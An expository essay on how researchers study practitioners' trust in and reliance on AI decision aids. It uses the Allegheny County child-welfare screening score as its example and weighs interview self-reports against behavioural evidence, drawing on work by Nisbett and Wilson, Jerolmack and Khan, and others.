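# What practitioners say about AI-assisted decisions and what they do

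## AI-assisted decisions and how researchers study them

An AI-assisted decision is one that a person makes after seeing an AI system's output, while remaining free to decide otherwise. Staff at the child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, have made such decisions since August 2016. When a teacher, for example, calls about a pupil who keeps coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes, a call screener records the report, looks up the family in the county's records and runs the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that gives a score from 1 to 20. The screener then recommends either sending an investigator ("screening in") or sending nobody ("screening out"), and a supervisor approves or changes the recommendation.

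*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the screener's score is calculated. Two statistical models, fitted to the county's past referrals, estimate each child's probability of placement outside the home and of another call to the hotline. The program sorts each probability into one of twenty bands, and the screener sees the highest band that any child in the report reaches on either model. A placement score of 18 or more is labeled "mandatory screen-in", but the screener may still screen the family out if her supervisor agrees.

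Suppose the score is 16 and she screens the call out. An interviewer who met her a week later could ask what she thought of the score, whether she had made up her mind before she ran the program, and what in the teacher's account worried or reassured her. A researcher with access to the county's records could see the score on her screen, her recommendation, what the supervisor did, and whether the family came back to the hotline's attention within the year. With records of a thousand calls, the researcher could also calculate how often she went along with high scores, which she probably doesn't know herself. But the records don't include her reasons, so a call screened out at 16 looks the same whether she doubted the score, ignored it, or knew that a colleague had visited the family on Monday.

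### The terms

The screener is a *practitioner*, a person who makes decisions as part of a job, as clinicians, judges and engineers do. A *self-report* is anything she says about her own attitudes, reasons or conduct in an interview, survey or diary, such as "I always read the file before I look at the score." *Behavioural evidence* is evidence of what she did that doesn't depend on her own description, such as a time stamp from when she opened the file.

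Everyday speech runs trust and reliance together, and a good deal of research has done the same. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on how people work with automated systems, found earlier writers defining trust variously as an expectation, a willingness to act and a state of vulnerability. To sort these out they borrowed a scheme from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs feed attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour as far as circumstances allow. On this scheme trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. *Trust* is a willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain: the screener feels comfortable leaning on the score although she cannot know how the family will fare. *Reliance* means letting the system's output determine or change a decision: she was about to screen the call out, saw a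 19 and screened it in. (Lee and See would strictly count a willingness to act as an intention, one step nearer to conduct. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve her goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. On either wording trust is a state of mind, and reliance is something she does.)

Separating trust from reliance matters because many other things affect whether people rely on a system. Lee and See mention operators who trust a system and mean to use it but lack the time, or for whom switching it on takes more effort than it saves. A screener with a long queue and a slow program is in that position. She may also think the score is worthless but follow it at 18 and above, because disagreeing means a conversation with her supervisor. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that, in work like hers, the score measures one kind of risk, while the decision also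 depends on resources, recent investigations and what the caller said, so the county does not expect her to follow the score every time. She can trust it completely as a measure of long-term risk and still have good reasons to decide against it. Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it, and that people still tend to rely on automation they trust.

*Overreliance* means following wrong advice, as when a duplicate record raises a family's score to 19 and the screener sends an investigator because of it. *Underreliance* means rejecting correct advice, as when the 19 is sound and she screens the family out. Both terms require a standard for judging whether advice is right, which is harder to establish at a hotline than in a field such as radiology, where a tumour is either present or absent. The score is a forecast about people, and a high probability is not a certainty,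 so if nothing happens to a child in a family that scored 19, that does not make the forecast wrong. A miscalculated score is a much clearer example of wrong advice.

Two further terms describe tendencies, so a single decision cannot establish either of them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow automated advice despite available evidence that it is wrong. A screener has it if she regularly screens in calls because of their high scores, even when the file shows that the man whose criminal record raised the score has moved out. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the bias also leads to errors of omission. For example, a screener might overlook a detail in a teacher's account that would have alarmed her if the score had not been low. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. A screener shows it if, after two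 scores that struck her as absurd, she relies on her own impression for every later call, although the scores identify endangered children better than she does.

### How an interview study is made

Much of what researchers believe about practitioners' trust and reliance comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer asks prepared questions and follows up freely on the answers. For *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025), with Valerie Chen and Hoda Heidari, all at Carnegie Mellon University, interviewed 16 people from an unusually wide range of fields: journalism, law, medicine and the public sector (public health and welfare). They wanted to learn why practitioners do or don't take up the AI tools available to them. The paper defines *adoption* as voluntary and consistent use of a tool. Reliance requires adoption, because a screener who never runs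 a program cannot be influenced by its score.

The team drew its first list of candidates from collaborators in each field and from people who had published articles about their experience with AI. It then asked for further names (snowball sampling). Of 58 people contacted, 16 took part: six of 24 in medicine, four of 13 in the public sector, four of 10 in journalism and two of 11 in law. Each received a $100 gift card. The team also accepted researchers who had worked closely with practitioners. Five of the 16 participants had research as their main area of expertise, including one of the two in law.

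The interviews took place over Zoom between October 2023 and October 2024 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Interviewers first asked about the participant's role, experience and familiarity with AI. The main questions were about what AI was used for in the participant's field, how people interacted with the systems, why they interacted that way, and what considerations should shape those interactions. Whenever a participant mentioned a particular use, the interviewers asked how practitioners worked with the tool and why they chose or avoided it. The prepared list had no question about the participant's own most recent decision with a tool, and participants could answer most of the questions from what colleagues do or from general opinion in the profession.

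The researchers then attached short labels, or codes, to passages of the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes over several rounds. In this method, called reflexive thematic analysis, the themes are the researchers' interpretation of the transcripts rather than a tally of answers. Yu and Talwalkar arrived at four factors behind adoption: the practitioner's background, her perception of the AI, the consequences she expects for herself (liability, reputation, workload), and the consequences she expects for others, such as her employer or her patients. They turned these factors into an "AI adoption sheet", a set of questions for developers and organisations to work through before deploying a tool. They have not yet tested whether the sheet helps.

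Interview studies like this one are good at finding what practitioners take into account. One participant from medicine observed that clinicians carry malpractice insurance and algorithms do not, and that a doctor who is liable for the outcome does not want instructions from a machine unless someone removes that liability. A single interview can reveal this concern, which log-in counts would not show. Sixteen interviews cannot show how many clinicians share it, or whether those clinicians use the tools less.

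The study nevertheless draws some conclusions about what practitioners do. It reports that journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff use AI to search and organise documents, while clinicians seldom use it for the comparable task of reviewing patient histories, and it attributes the difference to the four factors. The finding about clinicians is based on two of the six medical participants and on a 2017 survey by the consultancy PwC in which this use does not appear. The study has even less evidence on tools like the Allegheny score. Only one participant, whose main expertise was research, brought up scoring children for risk of harm. Yu and Talwalkar acknowledge the small sample and add that recruiting people who already had experience with AI may have biased it towards adoption.

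### Why interviews are so common

One reason is that the study took little money or time. The gift cards came to $1,600 in total, the conversations took at most 16 hours, and no hospital, law firm or newspaper had to share its files.

Evidence from records is much harder to collect than evidence from interviews. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a similar 1-to-20 score at a child-protection agency in another county. Teams of social workers could consult the score for a randomly chosen set of reported families and had to decide on the others without it. Grimon and Mills found that the workers consulted the score in at least 73 percent of decisions. Interviews could have produced only a rough estimate of this figure. The trial required anonymised notes from the teams' discussions, statewide hospital records that could be linked to child-welfare files,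 and an agency willing to withhold the tool at random.

Few agencies will grant that much access, and they have reason to refuse, since their records may show them failing. De-Arteaga and colleagues could study how screeners responded to miscalculated scores only because Allegheny County was open about a fault in its system. They remark that such faults are not uncommon but that agencies are rarely open about them. As a result, the agencies whose records researchers get to see may be better run, or at least more confident, than the rest.

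Records also cannot show what staff take a score to mean. The county commissioned Hornby Zeller Associates to evaluate how it had introduced the tool. *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018) reports a staff member's comment that "risk" in the tool meant the chance of later allegations or of placement in foster care, while hotline staff were used to it meaning imminent danger of serious harm. A screener who screens out a case with a score of 17 because the child is safe tonight may have understood the score and judged that it did not decide the case, or she may have taken it for a bad estimate of tonight's danger. The file shows the same disagreement either way, so researchers have to ask her which it was.

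### What depends on the answers

Developers and agencies act on what practitioners tell them. *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) studied workers' practices, difficulties and wishes so that designers could build better decision support. Hornby Zeller Associates found that fewer than half of the screeners thought the tool benefited their practice, and advised the county to increase "buy-in".

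If people are mistaken about their own reasons, designers who follow this kind of advice can end up fixing the wrong problem. Some Allegheny screeners complained that the score ignored a family's particular circumstances, and some complained that the program was slow and timed out. A county that thought the first complaint mattered more might add explanations to the screen, but these would not get screeners to use the score if the delays were what stopped them. A survey of opinions cannot determine which problem kept screeners from using it.

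The answers also bear on the larger claim that a human effectively oversees the system. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (DHS, 2024) states that screeners always keep the discretion to treat the score as one part of a wider view of risk. A policy document can establish that the rules give screeners this discretion, but effective oversight requires them to notice when a score is wrong, be prepared to contradict it, and then do so.

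Screeners do depart from the tool. Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that they agreed with the automatic screen-in flag 61 percent of the time over two years, though that figure alone does not show whether they departed from it for the right families. Nine screeners told Hornby Zeller Associates that they notified a supervisor when a score looked inaccurate. Even if all nine described their habits correctly, their answer covers only the scores that looked inaccurate to them, and oversight also has to catch wrong scores that look plausible.

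## What an interview answer can and cannot show

Nine Allegheny screeners told the county's evaluators that they notified a supervisor about scores that looked inaccurate. They may have been describing what they had done, what they planned to do, or what they thought a good screener does, and they would have used much the same words for each. The county can use their answer to estimate how many such scores reached a supervisor only if they were describing what they had done.

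### Six kinds of claim

An answer about an AI-assisted decision can contain at least six kinds of claim. The table gives an example of each from an imaginary call screener, with the evidence that would confirm it.

| Claim | Example | Evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | "I don't trust the score." | She gives similar answers on different days, to different people and to differently worded questions |
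| Endorsed rule | "You should read the file before you run the score." | She teaches the rule to new staff and objects when colleagues break it |
| Intention | "The next time I see an 18, I'll ring the school first." | She rings the school at the next 18, if nothing prevents her |
| Frequency | "I go against it about once a week." | A count of her decisions gives a similar figure |
| Cause | "I overrode it because the man had moved out." | Among calls that are otherwise alike, she goes against high scores more often when the file contains this fact |
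| Counterfactual | "I would have screened that call out without the score." | Screeners who cannot see a score screen out comparable calls |

People can sincerely endorse a rule that they often break. *Talk Is Cheap* (Jerolmack and Khan, 2014) describes a study of a small Kansas community whose residents publicly called drinking wrong and voted to keep the town dry, while many of them drank moderately at home. The vote is good evidence that they endorsed the rule, but anyone who used it to estimate how much they drank would have been badly wrong.

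An interview is about the most direct evidence of a person's attitudes. Records of their decisions would be a poor substitute, because people can follow a score they distrust.

Her claims about why she made a decision are harder to check. Suppose she says she overrode a score of 17 because the man with the criminal record had moved out. If the log shows she never opened the page with his address, she is either mistaken or learned about the move another way. If she did open it, she may still have had a different reason. Records can therefore cast doubt on her explanation of one decision more easily than confirm it. Researchers learn more by comparing many decisions, or by giving her test cases that differ only in where the man lives.

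A social worker's claim about what she would have decided without the score is hard to check, because once she has seen the score, nobody can observe her deciding the same call without it. A randomised trial like Grimon and Mills's can estimate how a score changes decisions on average, but even a perfect trial would not show what one social worker would have done about one family.

### "I always form my own view before I look at the score"

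Suppose a screener tells an interviewer that she always opens the file before she runs the score. She is making a claim about both frequency and order. If the county's software logs when she does each, a researcher can check the claim over a thousand calls. A single call on which she ran the score first would refute "always", although she may have meant only that she usually works this way.

The log cannot show whether she had formed a view before she saw the score. She may have opened the file, skimmed it and waited. A researcher could require her to type a provisional recommendation before the program displays the score, but that would change the behavior being studied by making her form a view on calls where she might otherwise not have.

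Practitioners who call a view "my own" imply, roughly, that they would have reached it even if the tool did not exist. Forming the view before seeing the score does not establish this, because people who work with a score learn to anticipate it. A child-protection worker whom Snow interviewed for *From satisficing to artificing* (2021) could look at a person's history, predict a very high score and usually be right. The tool could therefore influence that worker's view before the worker saw the score.

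An interviewee may also be stating a rule when they seem to be describing what they do. Jerolmack and Khan discuss a 1958 study by Lois Dean, who asked factory workers how often they went to union meetings and found from observation that they exaggerated. Dean thought that the workers, largely without noticing, had instead reported how often they pictured themselves attending or how often it would be appropriate to attend. Similarly, a screener who says "I always read the file first" could be expressing a belief about what a professional does.

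Finally, a listener is likely to infer that her own view decides the matter, which she never said. Her sentence would still be true if she formed a view on every call, then saw the score and changed her mind whenever the two disagreed. An interviewer can avoid some of this confusion by asking what she opened first on the last call she took, and what she was planning to recommend at that point. Her answer could still be wrong, but it would describe one event that a researcher could look up.

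### The argument against inferring conduct from talk

Jerolmack and Khan call it the *attitudinal fallacy* to infer what people do in real situations from what they say about their attitudes or actions. They aimed the charge at their own discipline, and particularly at sociologists who study culture through interviews. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The researcher wants to explain what people do in real situations.
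2. What people say is evidence of what they do only if the two are consistent.
3. They are often inconsistent, and no simple formula predicts when they will match.
4. The mismatch arises largely because people speak in one situation and act in another, so more skilful questioning will not remove it.

They conclude that researchers should not use what people say as a proxy for what they do without evidence that statements of that kind predict behavior, as there is for polls and voting.

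In *Methodological Pluralism and the Possibilities and Limits of Interviewing* (2014), the sociologists Lamont and Swidler call the question of whether attitudes match behaviour too narrow. They interview people to learn how they classify others, what they imagine and what they consider a worthwhile life. Swidler, for example, found that middle-class Americans thought about love in one way when deciding whether to commit to someone and in quite another when trying to keep a relationship going. This difference would be hard to discover only by watching couples.

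This is a good defence of interviewing, but it doesn't answer most of Jerolmack and Khan's argument, because they had already exempted researchers who make no claims about conduct. They add that the exemption no longer applies if such a researcher assumes, without saying so, that people act as they talk. Whether their starting point holds therefore depends on the research question. A designer who wants to know what "risk" means to hotline staff should interview them, but a county that wants to know whether staff catch wrong scores is asking about conduct.

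Tavory (2020), summarising the debate in *Interviews and Inference*, notes a related reply, that talk is itself a kind of action. Lamont argued in 1992 that people draw many social boundaries mainly by talking, so an interviewer who hears them do it is observing behaviour. Jerolmack and Khan grant that speech is behaviour but deny that anyone can infer other behaviour from it. They seem right. When a screener tells her supervisor that a score is too high, her words are part of the decision, but telling an interviewer that she often does this is a different act, done in front of a stranger and with no child's safety at stake.

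The requirement of consistency is too strict. If every screener reported twice as many overrides as she made, a researcher who knew this could halve the answers and get the right total. Lamont and Swidler point out that survey researchers have spent generations devising corrections for inaccurate answers. But a correction works only if researchers know the size of the error for the people they are studying. Jerolmack and Khan cite research in which Americans reported attending church about twice as often as they did, while Europeans showed no such bias. If someone compared the uncorrected answers, part of the apparent difference in attendance would come from misreporting. Interviewers who compare AI use across professions, as Yu and Talwalkar did, face the same problem if clinicians and journalists misreport to different degrees.

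### LaPiere's journey and later evidence

The best-known evidence that people don't always do what they say comes from the early 1930s, when the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a young Chinese couple, at a time of widespread prejudice against Asians. They visited 251 hotels, restaurants and campgrounds, and only one turned them away. Six months later LaPiere wrote to these businesses to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 replies, 118 (92 percent) were refusals and only one was a clear yes. The follow-up was a postal survey, although Jerolmack and Khan describe it as telephone calls.

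The comparison has weaknesses. Almost half the businesses never replied. The person who answered the letter may not have been the clerk or waiter who met the couple. The letter asked about Chinese guests in general, but the staff met a particular couple, accompanied by LaPiere, and would have had to turn them away in person. So a proprietor could have answered honestly that he did not want Chinese guests, even though his employee had let these two in.

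Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that readers have commonly misinterpreted LaPiere's result as a gap between attitudes and behaviour. They use "attitude" to mean a tendency to act in a certain way, whereas Lee and See use it to mean a state of mind. On their reading, LaPiere found a gap between people's true attitudes and what a questionnaire measures. This changes what the study shows about attitudes, but the letters remain a very poor guide to what had happened at the front desk.

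Jerolmack and Khan also rely on a 2005 study by Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian, who compared employers' answers about a hypothetical black applicant with a criminal record with their responses when such men applied for jobs. The survey answers implied that 61.7 percent of employers would call the applicant back, but 14.7 percent did. These employers claimed to discriminate less than they did, whereas LaPiere's proprietors had claimed to discriminate more, so a researcher could not have assumed the direction of the error. Some of the gap would probably have appeared even if every employer had been sincere, because a manager may be willing to hire such a man and still prefer another applicant that week. This is a reason to treat willingness and hiring as separate claims, and it doesn't justify using the survey figure as a hiring rate.

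People's answers sometimes match their behaviour much more closely than this. In studies of voting, Jerolmack and Khan report a consistency between attitude and behaviour as high as 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect match. The evidence therefore shows that accuracy varies a great deal from one subject to another, not that talk is generally worthless. This variation is enough to support their argument, because a researcher who has not checked does not know whether the case at hand is more like voting or more like hiring.

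### Whether better questions would help

Stephen Vaisey, another sociologist of culture, had already proposed a different solution in 2009. He agreed that people in interviews mostly produce justifications, and suggested that they cannot articulate the dispositions that move them. Multiple-choice surveys might reach these dispositions, he argued, because choosing an answer quickly resembles everyday decision-making. He compared an interview to describing a suspect to a sketch artist, and a survey to picking the suspect out of a line-up. As evidence, he showed that teenagers' answers in 2002 to a multiple-choice question about how they decide what is right predicted what they reported in 2005 about drinking, drug use, cheating at school and keeping secrets from their parents.

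Jerolmack and Khan respond that the teenagers themselves reported both the attitudes and the behavior being compared. Nobody observed them drinking or cheating, so the result may mainly show that people answer different questionnaires in similar ways. Vaisey's result is still useful, since a survey answer that predicts anything three years later measures something fairly stable. But the same objection applies to a study in which clinicians rate their trust in an AI tool and then estimate how often they follow it. A strong correlation between their ratings and their estimates would not show that the estimates are accurate.

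Vaisey's *The "Attitudinal Fallacy" Is a Fallacy* (2014) replied to the charge, and its subtitle called for many methods in the study of culture. Cerulo's *Reassessing the Problem* (2014) used work on culture and cognition to argue for a more moderate version of the critique. Pugh's *What good are interviews for thinking about culture?* (2013) had earlier defended in-depth interviews against the claim that they cannot reach the practical, half-conscious level at which people act. If Pugh is right, a skilled interviewer can learn about more than official reasons, which would make interviews a richer source of hypotheses about why a screener hesitates over a 16. Someone would still have to check how often the screener hesitates.

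Interviews can also mislead, particularly about causes. Lamont and Swidler concede that interviews encourage people to tell coherent stories, so a life recounted in hindsight seems to have had a direction it lacked at the time. A screener who explains last week's override may likewise give a tidier reason than the one she had.

Jerolmack and Khan end their argument by explaining why what people say differs from what they do. They borrow an example from the 1950s about a young housewife who tells an interviewer that she believes in careful budgeting, and later buys a dress she cannot afford while shopping with a friend she feels some rivalry with. They think it would be a mistake to ask which of the two reveals her real attitude, because she meant what she said in the interview and was in a different situation in the shop.

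Lamont and Swidler answer that a researcher who follows people around also creates an artificial situation. They add that an observer cannot see much of what shapes a person's actions, such as a prison record or relatives who would help in an emergency. An observer at the hotline would not see that a supervisor had reprimanded a screener last month for screening out a similar call, and might have to ask the screener about it. This is a good reason to doubt that watching people is enough, and Jerolmack and Khan do not claim that it solves every problem. But the limits of observation do not make what people say a reliable guide to what they do.

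Their main conclusion does not depend on the claim about situations. If people misdescribed their conduct because they were lying or had forgotten, a researcher would have just as much reason to check. The argument requires that the accuracy of accounts varies and that the researcher wants to know about conduct. Where both hold, the person who infers what practitioners do from what they say still has the burden of proof.

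### Two interview studies

For *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2024), Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues interviewed seven people who build AI systems or manage their development, and seven who had been subject to AI-assisted decisions, mostly as job applicants. The paper calls the first group "AI practitioners", but none of the 14 took part as someone who makes decisions with a tool's help. Participants had to define trust between humans and AI in their own words and say what they thought affected it.

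Several of the developers and managers distinguished trust from reliance without being prompted by a textbook definition. Three warned that inferring users' trust from their behaviour could be misleading, and the chief executive of a small legal-technology company observed that users may follow a recommendation because they "have no other solutions". Another developer, however, took continued use without too many complaints as a sign that trust was intact. These people's words are the right evidence for the claim that they draw such distinctions. But Vereschak and colleagues recruited participants partly through friends and colleagues, so the interviews cannot show how common the distinction is among developers, let alone among doctors or judges.

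The paper has weaker evidence for its claim that other people influence trust in AI more strongly than the system's features do. One of its research questions asked what developers *think* influences trust, and elsewhere the paper describes the result more carefully, as the importance that interviewees attribute to relationships. The summary of the findings turns this into a causal claim. For instance, one chief product officer said that users who learn that 90 percent of 10,000 others found the AI's feedback interesting will tend to trust it. This may well be true, and an experiment could test it by giving this information to some users and withholding it from others.

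Eight of the 14 interviewees said certification affects trust in an AI system. One interviewee, a research manager at a large company, was not convinced because there was not yet enough scientific evidence that certification builds trust.

Snow set out to learn what practitioners do with AI tools. She interviewed 13 practitioners in children's services about three tools: a British dashboard that raises risk flags, a risk score in an American county, and a British program that writes a two-page brief on a family. She wanted to know whether they ignored the tool, deferred to it, or combined it with their own judgement. She calls this last approach "artificing", after Herbert Simon's "satisficing" (settling for a decision that is good enough). She put nine people in the combining group, five in the ignoring group and one in the deferring group, counting two people twice. She concluded that artificing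 was the most common type of use and that deference was rare.

Snow classified the practitioners by how they described themselves, and nobody counted how often any of them changed a decision. She counted people as artificing if they showed a willingness to reconsider or change a decision because of the tool, which is closer to an attitude or an intention than to a record of use. Those she counted as averse said the tool had no effect on their decisions, which is a claim about what they would have decided without it.

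Five of the 13 were not using the tool in their work. Snow says their answers are hypothetical, but she includes them in the totals. The interviews she quotes show that at least two of the five people counted as ignoring a tool were not using one. The low number for deference is also hard to interpret, because one practitioner said she and her colleagues had been told not to base decisions solely on the tool. She would have had to admit to disobeying those instructions to describe herself as deferring.

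As a partial check, Snow gave each practitioner three written cases and asked how they would decide. One woman who used the dashboard had said that neither five flags nor none would guide her decision. Snow then described a child who had five flags but had given the practitioner no cause for concern in her own earlier contact, and the woman said she would investigate immediately. Snow classed this as deference but allowed that it may have been ordinary caution about a child who might be in danger. The exercise shows that what someone says about her decisions in general can differ from what she says about a specific case. But the second answer is also a self-report, about an imaginary child, and only her handling of real cases with five flags could show which answer was more accurate.

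The interviews are much better evidence of what practitioners believed about the tools than of what they did with them. Some thought the software could not use qualitative information, such as the state of a family's home, although both AI tools used case notes. One had no idea how the risk score was produced. Snow could compare these beliefs with how the tools worked, and an agency could act on the mistakes without knowing how often practitioners followed the score.

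It is less clear that the five who said they ignored a tool were showing algorithm aversion, because Snow did not measure whether the tool's advice was better than their own judgement. One of them had visited a school to discuss a child the dashboard had flagged as high risk, and learned there that the child had died. She had some reason to ignore a tool with out-of-date data.

Snow also makes the opposite inference, from what practitioners do to what they think. Allegheny screeners had overridden the automatic screen-in flag 39 percent of the time. Snow describes this as 39 percent of practitioners and treats it as possible algorithm aversion. The county's figure is a share of decisions, so every screener could have disagreed with the flag occasionally. The figure also doesn't show why they disagreed. The developers interviewed by Vereschak and colleagues saw the same problem with inferring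 trust from behaviour.

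## Why people misreport their own decisions

Suppose a screener says she always opens the file before she runs the score, but the log shows otherwise. She may never have noticed the order, she may have forgotten it by the time of the interview, or she may remember it and not want to say.

Practitioners may misreport a decision because they are embarrassed, because they never knew the answer, or because they have forgotten it. To get a better answer, a researcher has to know which of these happened. Promising anonymity might help if practitioners are embarrassed, but it can't help them report something they never knew. Asking them on the day of the decision helps only if the problem is memory.

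### Not knowing

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often have no direct access to what caused their judgments. In their best-known experiment, researchers posing as consumer surveyors asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether it could have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Nisbett and Wilson were not sure why position had this effect, but suggested that shoppers tend to look at everything before choosing.

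They conceded that some people may have known about the effect but denied it to avoid looking silly.

A second experiment, by Nisbett and Bellows, is closer to professional work. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five facts independently: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether she had superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. This let them calculate how much each fact changed the average rating. The readers rated how likable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed, then said how much each fact had influenced each rating. Observers, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect them.

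The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | −.31 | .89 |
| Sympathetic | .14 | .84 |
| Intelligent | .94 | .99 |
| Flexible | .11 | .77 |

The readers were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but the observers were just as accurate (.98) without having read anything. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on shared beliefs about what makes a person seem intelligent or likable, and that the readers' reports were correct only where those beliefs happened to be. They proposed counting a correct report as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This test is hard for interviews to pass. If someone who has never worked at a hotline could guess that screeners will mention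 a family's previous referrals, a screener who mentions them has told the interviewer little about her own decisions.

Each correlation in the experiment compares only five pairs of averages, though, and averages can hide what individuals know. If half the readers liked the applicant more for spilling the coffee and the other half liked her less, and every one of them knew it, the average effect and the average report would both be near zero. Nisbett and Wilson also say that they chose most of the ratings because they expected people to be wrong about them, so the results show that such errors happen but not how common they are.

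People can also say that something influenced them when it made no difference. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, but 55 percent said it had lowered at least one rating. A clinician who says a tool's explanations persuaded her to follow it could be making the same mistake.

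A philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that sceptics about introspection confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. On this view, a shopper might know that she was comparing the stockings for sheerness without knowing why she preferred the pair on the right. The distinction seems sound and may well be enough to defend introspection, but it does little to help an agency find out whether a score changed a decision, because that is a question about causes.

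### When verbal reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, accepted that people in such experiments had been no more accurate than observers, but explained it differently. In their model, people can report information they were attending to at the time, which is held briefly in short-term memory. Inaccurate reports come mainly from questions about information people never attended to, because they then have to infer an answer.

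They give the example of someone who has just solved a problem and is asked whether she used subgoals. A "yes" is weak evidence, because she could easily say it without remembering anything about her solution. If she immediately describes a particular subgoal that fits the other evidence of how she reached the solution, her answer is hard to explain unless she remembers using it. By the same reasoning, a screener who says "I considered the whole file" gives much weaker evidence than one who says "I saw that the grandmother had moved in, so I rang the school."

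Even the second screener may not know how much the grandmother affected her decision. She can report noticing the fact, but Ericsson and Simon's model doesn't imply that she ever attended to how much weight she gave it. They themselves say that people's reasons for what they do may often be unavailable to them, so they disagree with Nisbett and Wilson less than the two papers' titles suggest. Practitioners can often say what they looked at, but they are much less reliable about how much it affected their decisions.

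Ericsson and Simon add that mental steps tend to become automatic with repetition, leaving people fewer thoughts to report. This makes it harder to interview experts about how they decide. A screener in her first month may be able to describe every step because she still has to think about each one, while a colleague with ten years' experience may decide faster and have less to say about how.

### Comparing stated and actual weights

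Researchers can test whether one person knows what drives her decisions by a method called *policy capturing*. ("Policy" here means her own pattern of deciding.) For a call screener it would work like this:

1. Collect many of her decisions, perhaps 300 calls, and record the facts that were available to her on each one. Researchers call these facts *cues*.
2. Fit a regression, a formula that predicts her decisions from the cues. For a yes-or-no decision the usual form is log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … , where p is the probability that she sends an investigator, each x is a cue and each b is its weight. Putting the cues on a common scale first allows the weights to be compared.
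3. Check the formula on calls that were not used to fit it. If it predicts them badly, its weights say little about her.
4. Ask her to divide 100 points among the cues according to how much each one matters to her, and convert the fitted weights into shares of 100 as well.
5. Compare the two sets. The closer they are, the greater her *self-insight*.

Here is an invented result for one screener.

| Cue | Points she gives it | Share in the fitted formula |
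|---|---|---|
| Previous referrals | 40 | 20 |
| Seriousness of the caller's report | 30 | 15 |
| Age of the youngest child | 20 | 10 |
| Risk score | 10 | 55 |

She is exactly right about how the first three cues compare with one another, and her only mistake is thinking that she hardly uses the score. Yet the correlation between the two columns is −.63, which suggests that she has her own policy backwards. Because a single figure for self-insight can hide this, it helps to look at the weights themselves.

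Unlike the experiment with the job applicant, this method compares each person with herself. But the fitted weights can be wrong too. If the score is calculated partly from previous referrals, families with many referrals will tend to have high scores, making it hard to tell which of the two she responded to. The regression also leaves out anything that nobody recorded, such as fear in the caller's voice. Researchers can avoid the overlap by writing cases in which the cues vary independently, though she may decide these cases differently than she would at work.

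Even a formula that predicts well may not describe how a person thinks. In a 2001 study, Mandeep Dhami and Peter Ayton gave English magistrates written bail cases and fitted several kinds of rule to their decisions. Bail law requires magistrates to consider factors such as the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's record and ties to the community. Dhami and Ayton found that a simple rule using very few of the facts described many magistrates' decisions about as well as a formula that weighed them all. A magistrate who says she weighs everything may be repeating what the law requires of her, which is the kind of shared belief Nisbett and Wilson described. Or she may have read every fact and found that most of them rarely changed her mind. The fitted rule is consistent with both explanations, and it casts doubt only on the claim that everything *affected*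 her decision.

Another objection is that people may divide 100 points badly because the task is strange, even if they know their own policies fairly well. Reilly and Doherty tested this around 1990 by showing students a set of fitted policies that included their own. Many students could pick out their own, which suggests that stated weights understate self-insight. But recognizing a policy is easier than stating one, because a student whose stated weights are poor could still choose correctly if everyone else's policy matched her beliefs about herself even less. Interviewers ask practitioners to state how they decide, so the errors in stated weights are the ones that affect interview studies.

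### Not remembering

In a flight simulator study that Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, an automated display falsely warned airline pilots of an engine fire, while the other instruments showed no sign of one. The pilots who received this warning shut the engine down, and most of them later remembered at least one other sign of fire that had not been there.

In an interview, these pilots would have described checking the warning against another instrument, which is just what a careful pilot should do. A researcher without the simulator's records would have had no reason to doubt them, and might have reported that pilots confirm automated warnings before they act. The false memories made automation bias look like good practice. (Some of the pilots may also have been defending themselves, since they had just shut down a healthy engine. But a pilot can sincerely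 remember something that also happens to excuse her.)

Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people's explanations of their decisions would become more stereotyped over time, because people may forget what influenced them and invent plausible influences instead. If they are right, a screener interviewed a week after a call will give an explanation closer to the training manual than she would have given that afternoon.

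Psychologists have tried to get around this problem by asking people to think aloud while they decide. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) compared thinking aloud with reporting afterwards on four quite different tasks. The later reports contained substantial forgetting or fabrication on all four. But thinking aloud generally slowed people down, and on two of the tasks (simple addition and choosing between two gambles) it changed how accurate they were. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that thinking aloud generally produced more material, and more insight into the steps of a decision, than asking later.

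Thinking aloud may be worth the disturbance for a radiologist reading a scan alone. A call screener could hardly do it with a worried teacher on the line, but could dictate a few sentences right after hanging up, which would at least give her less time to forget.

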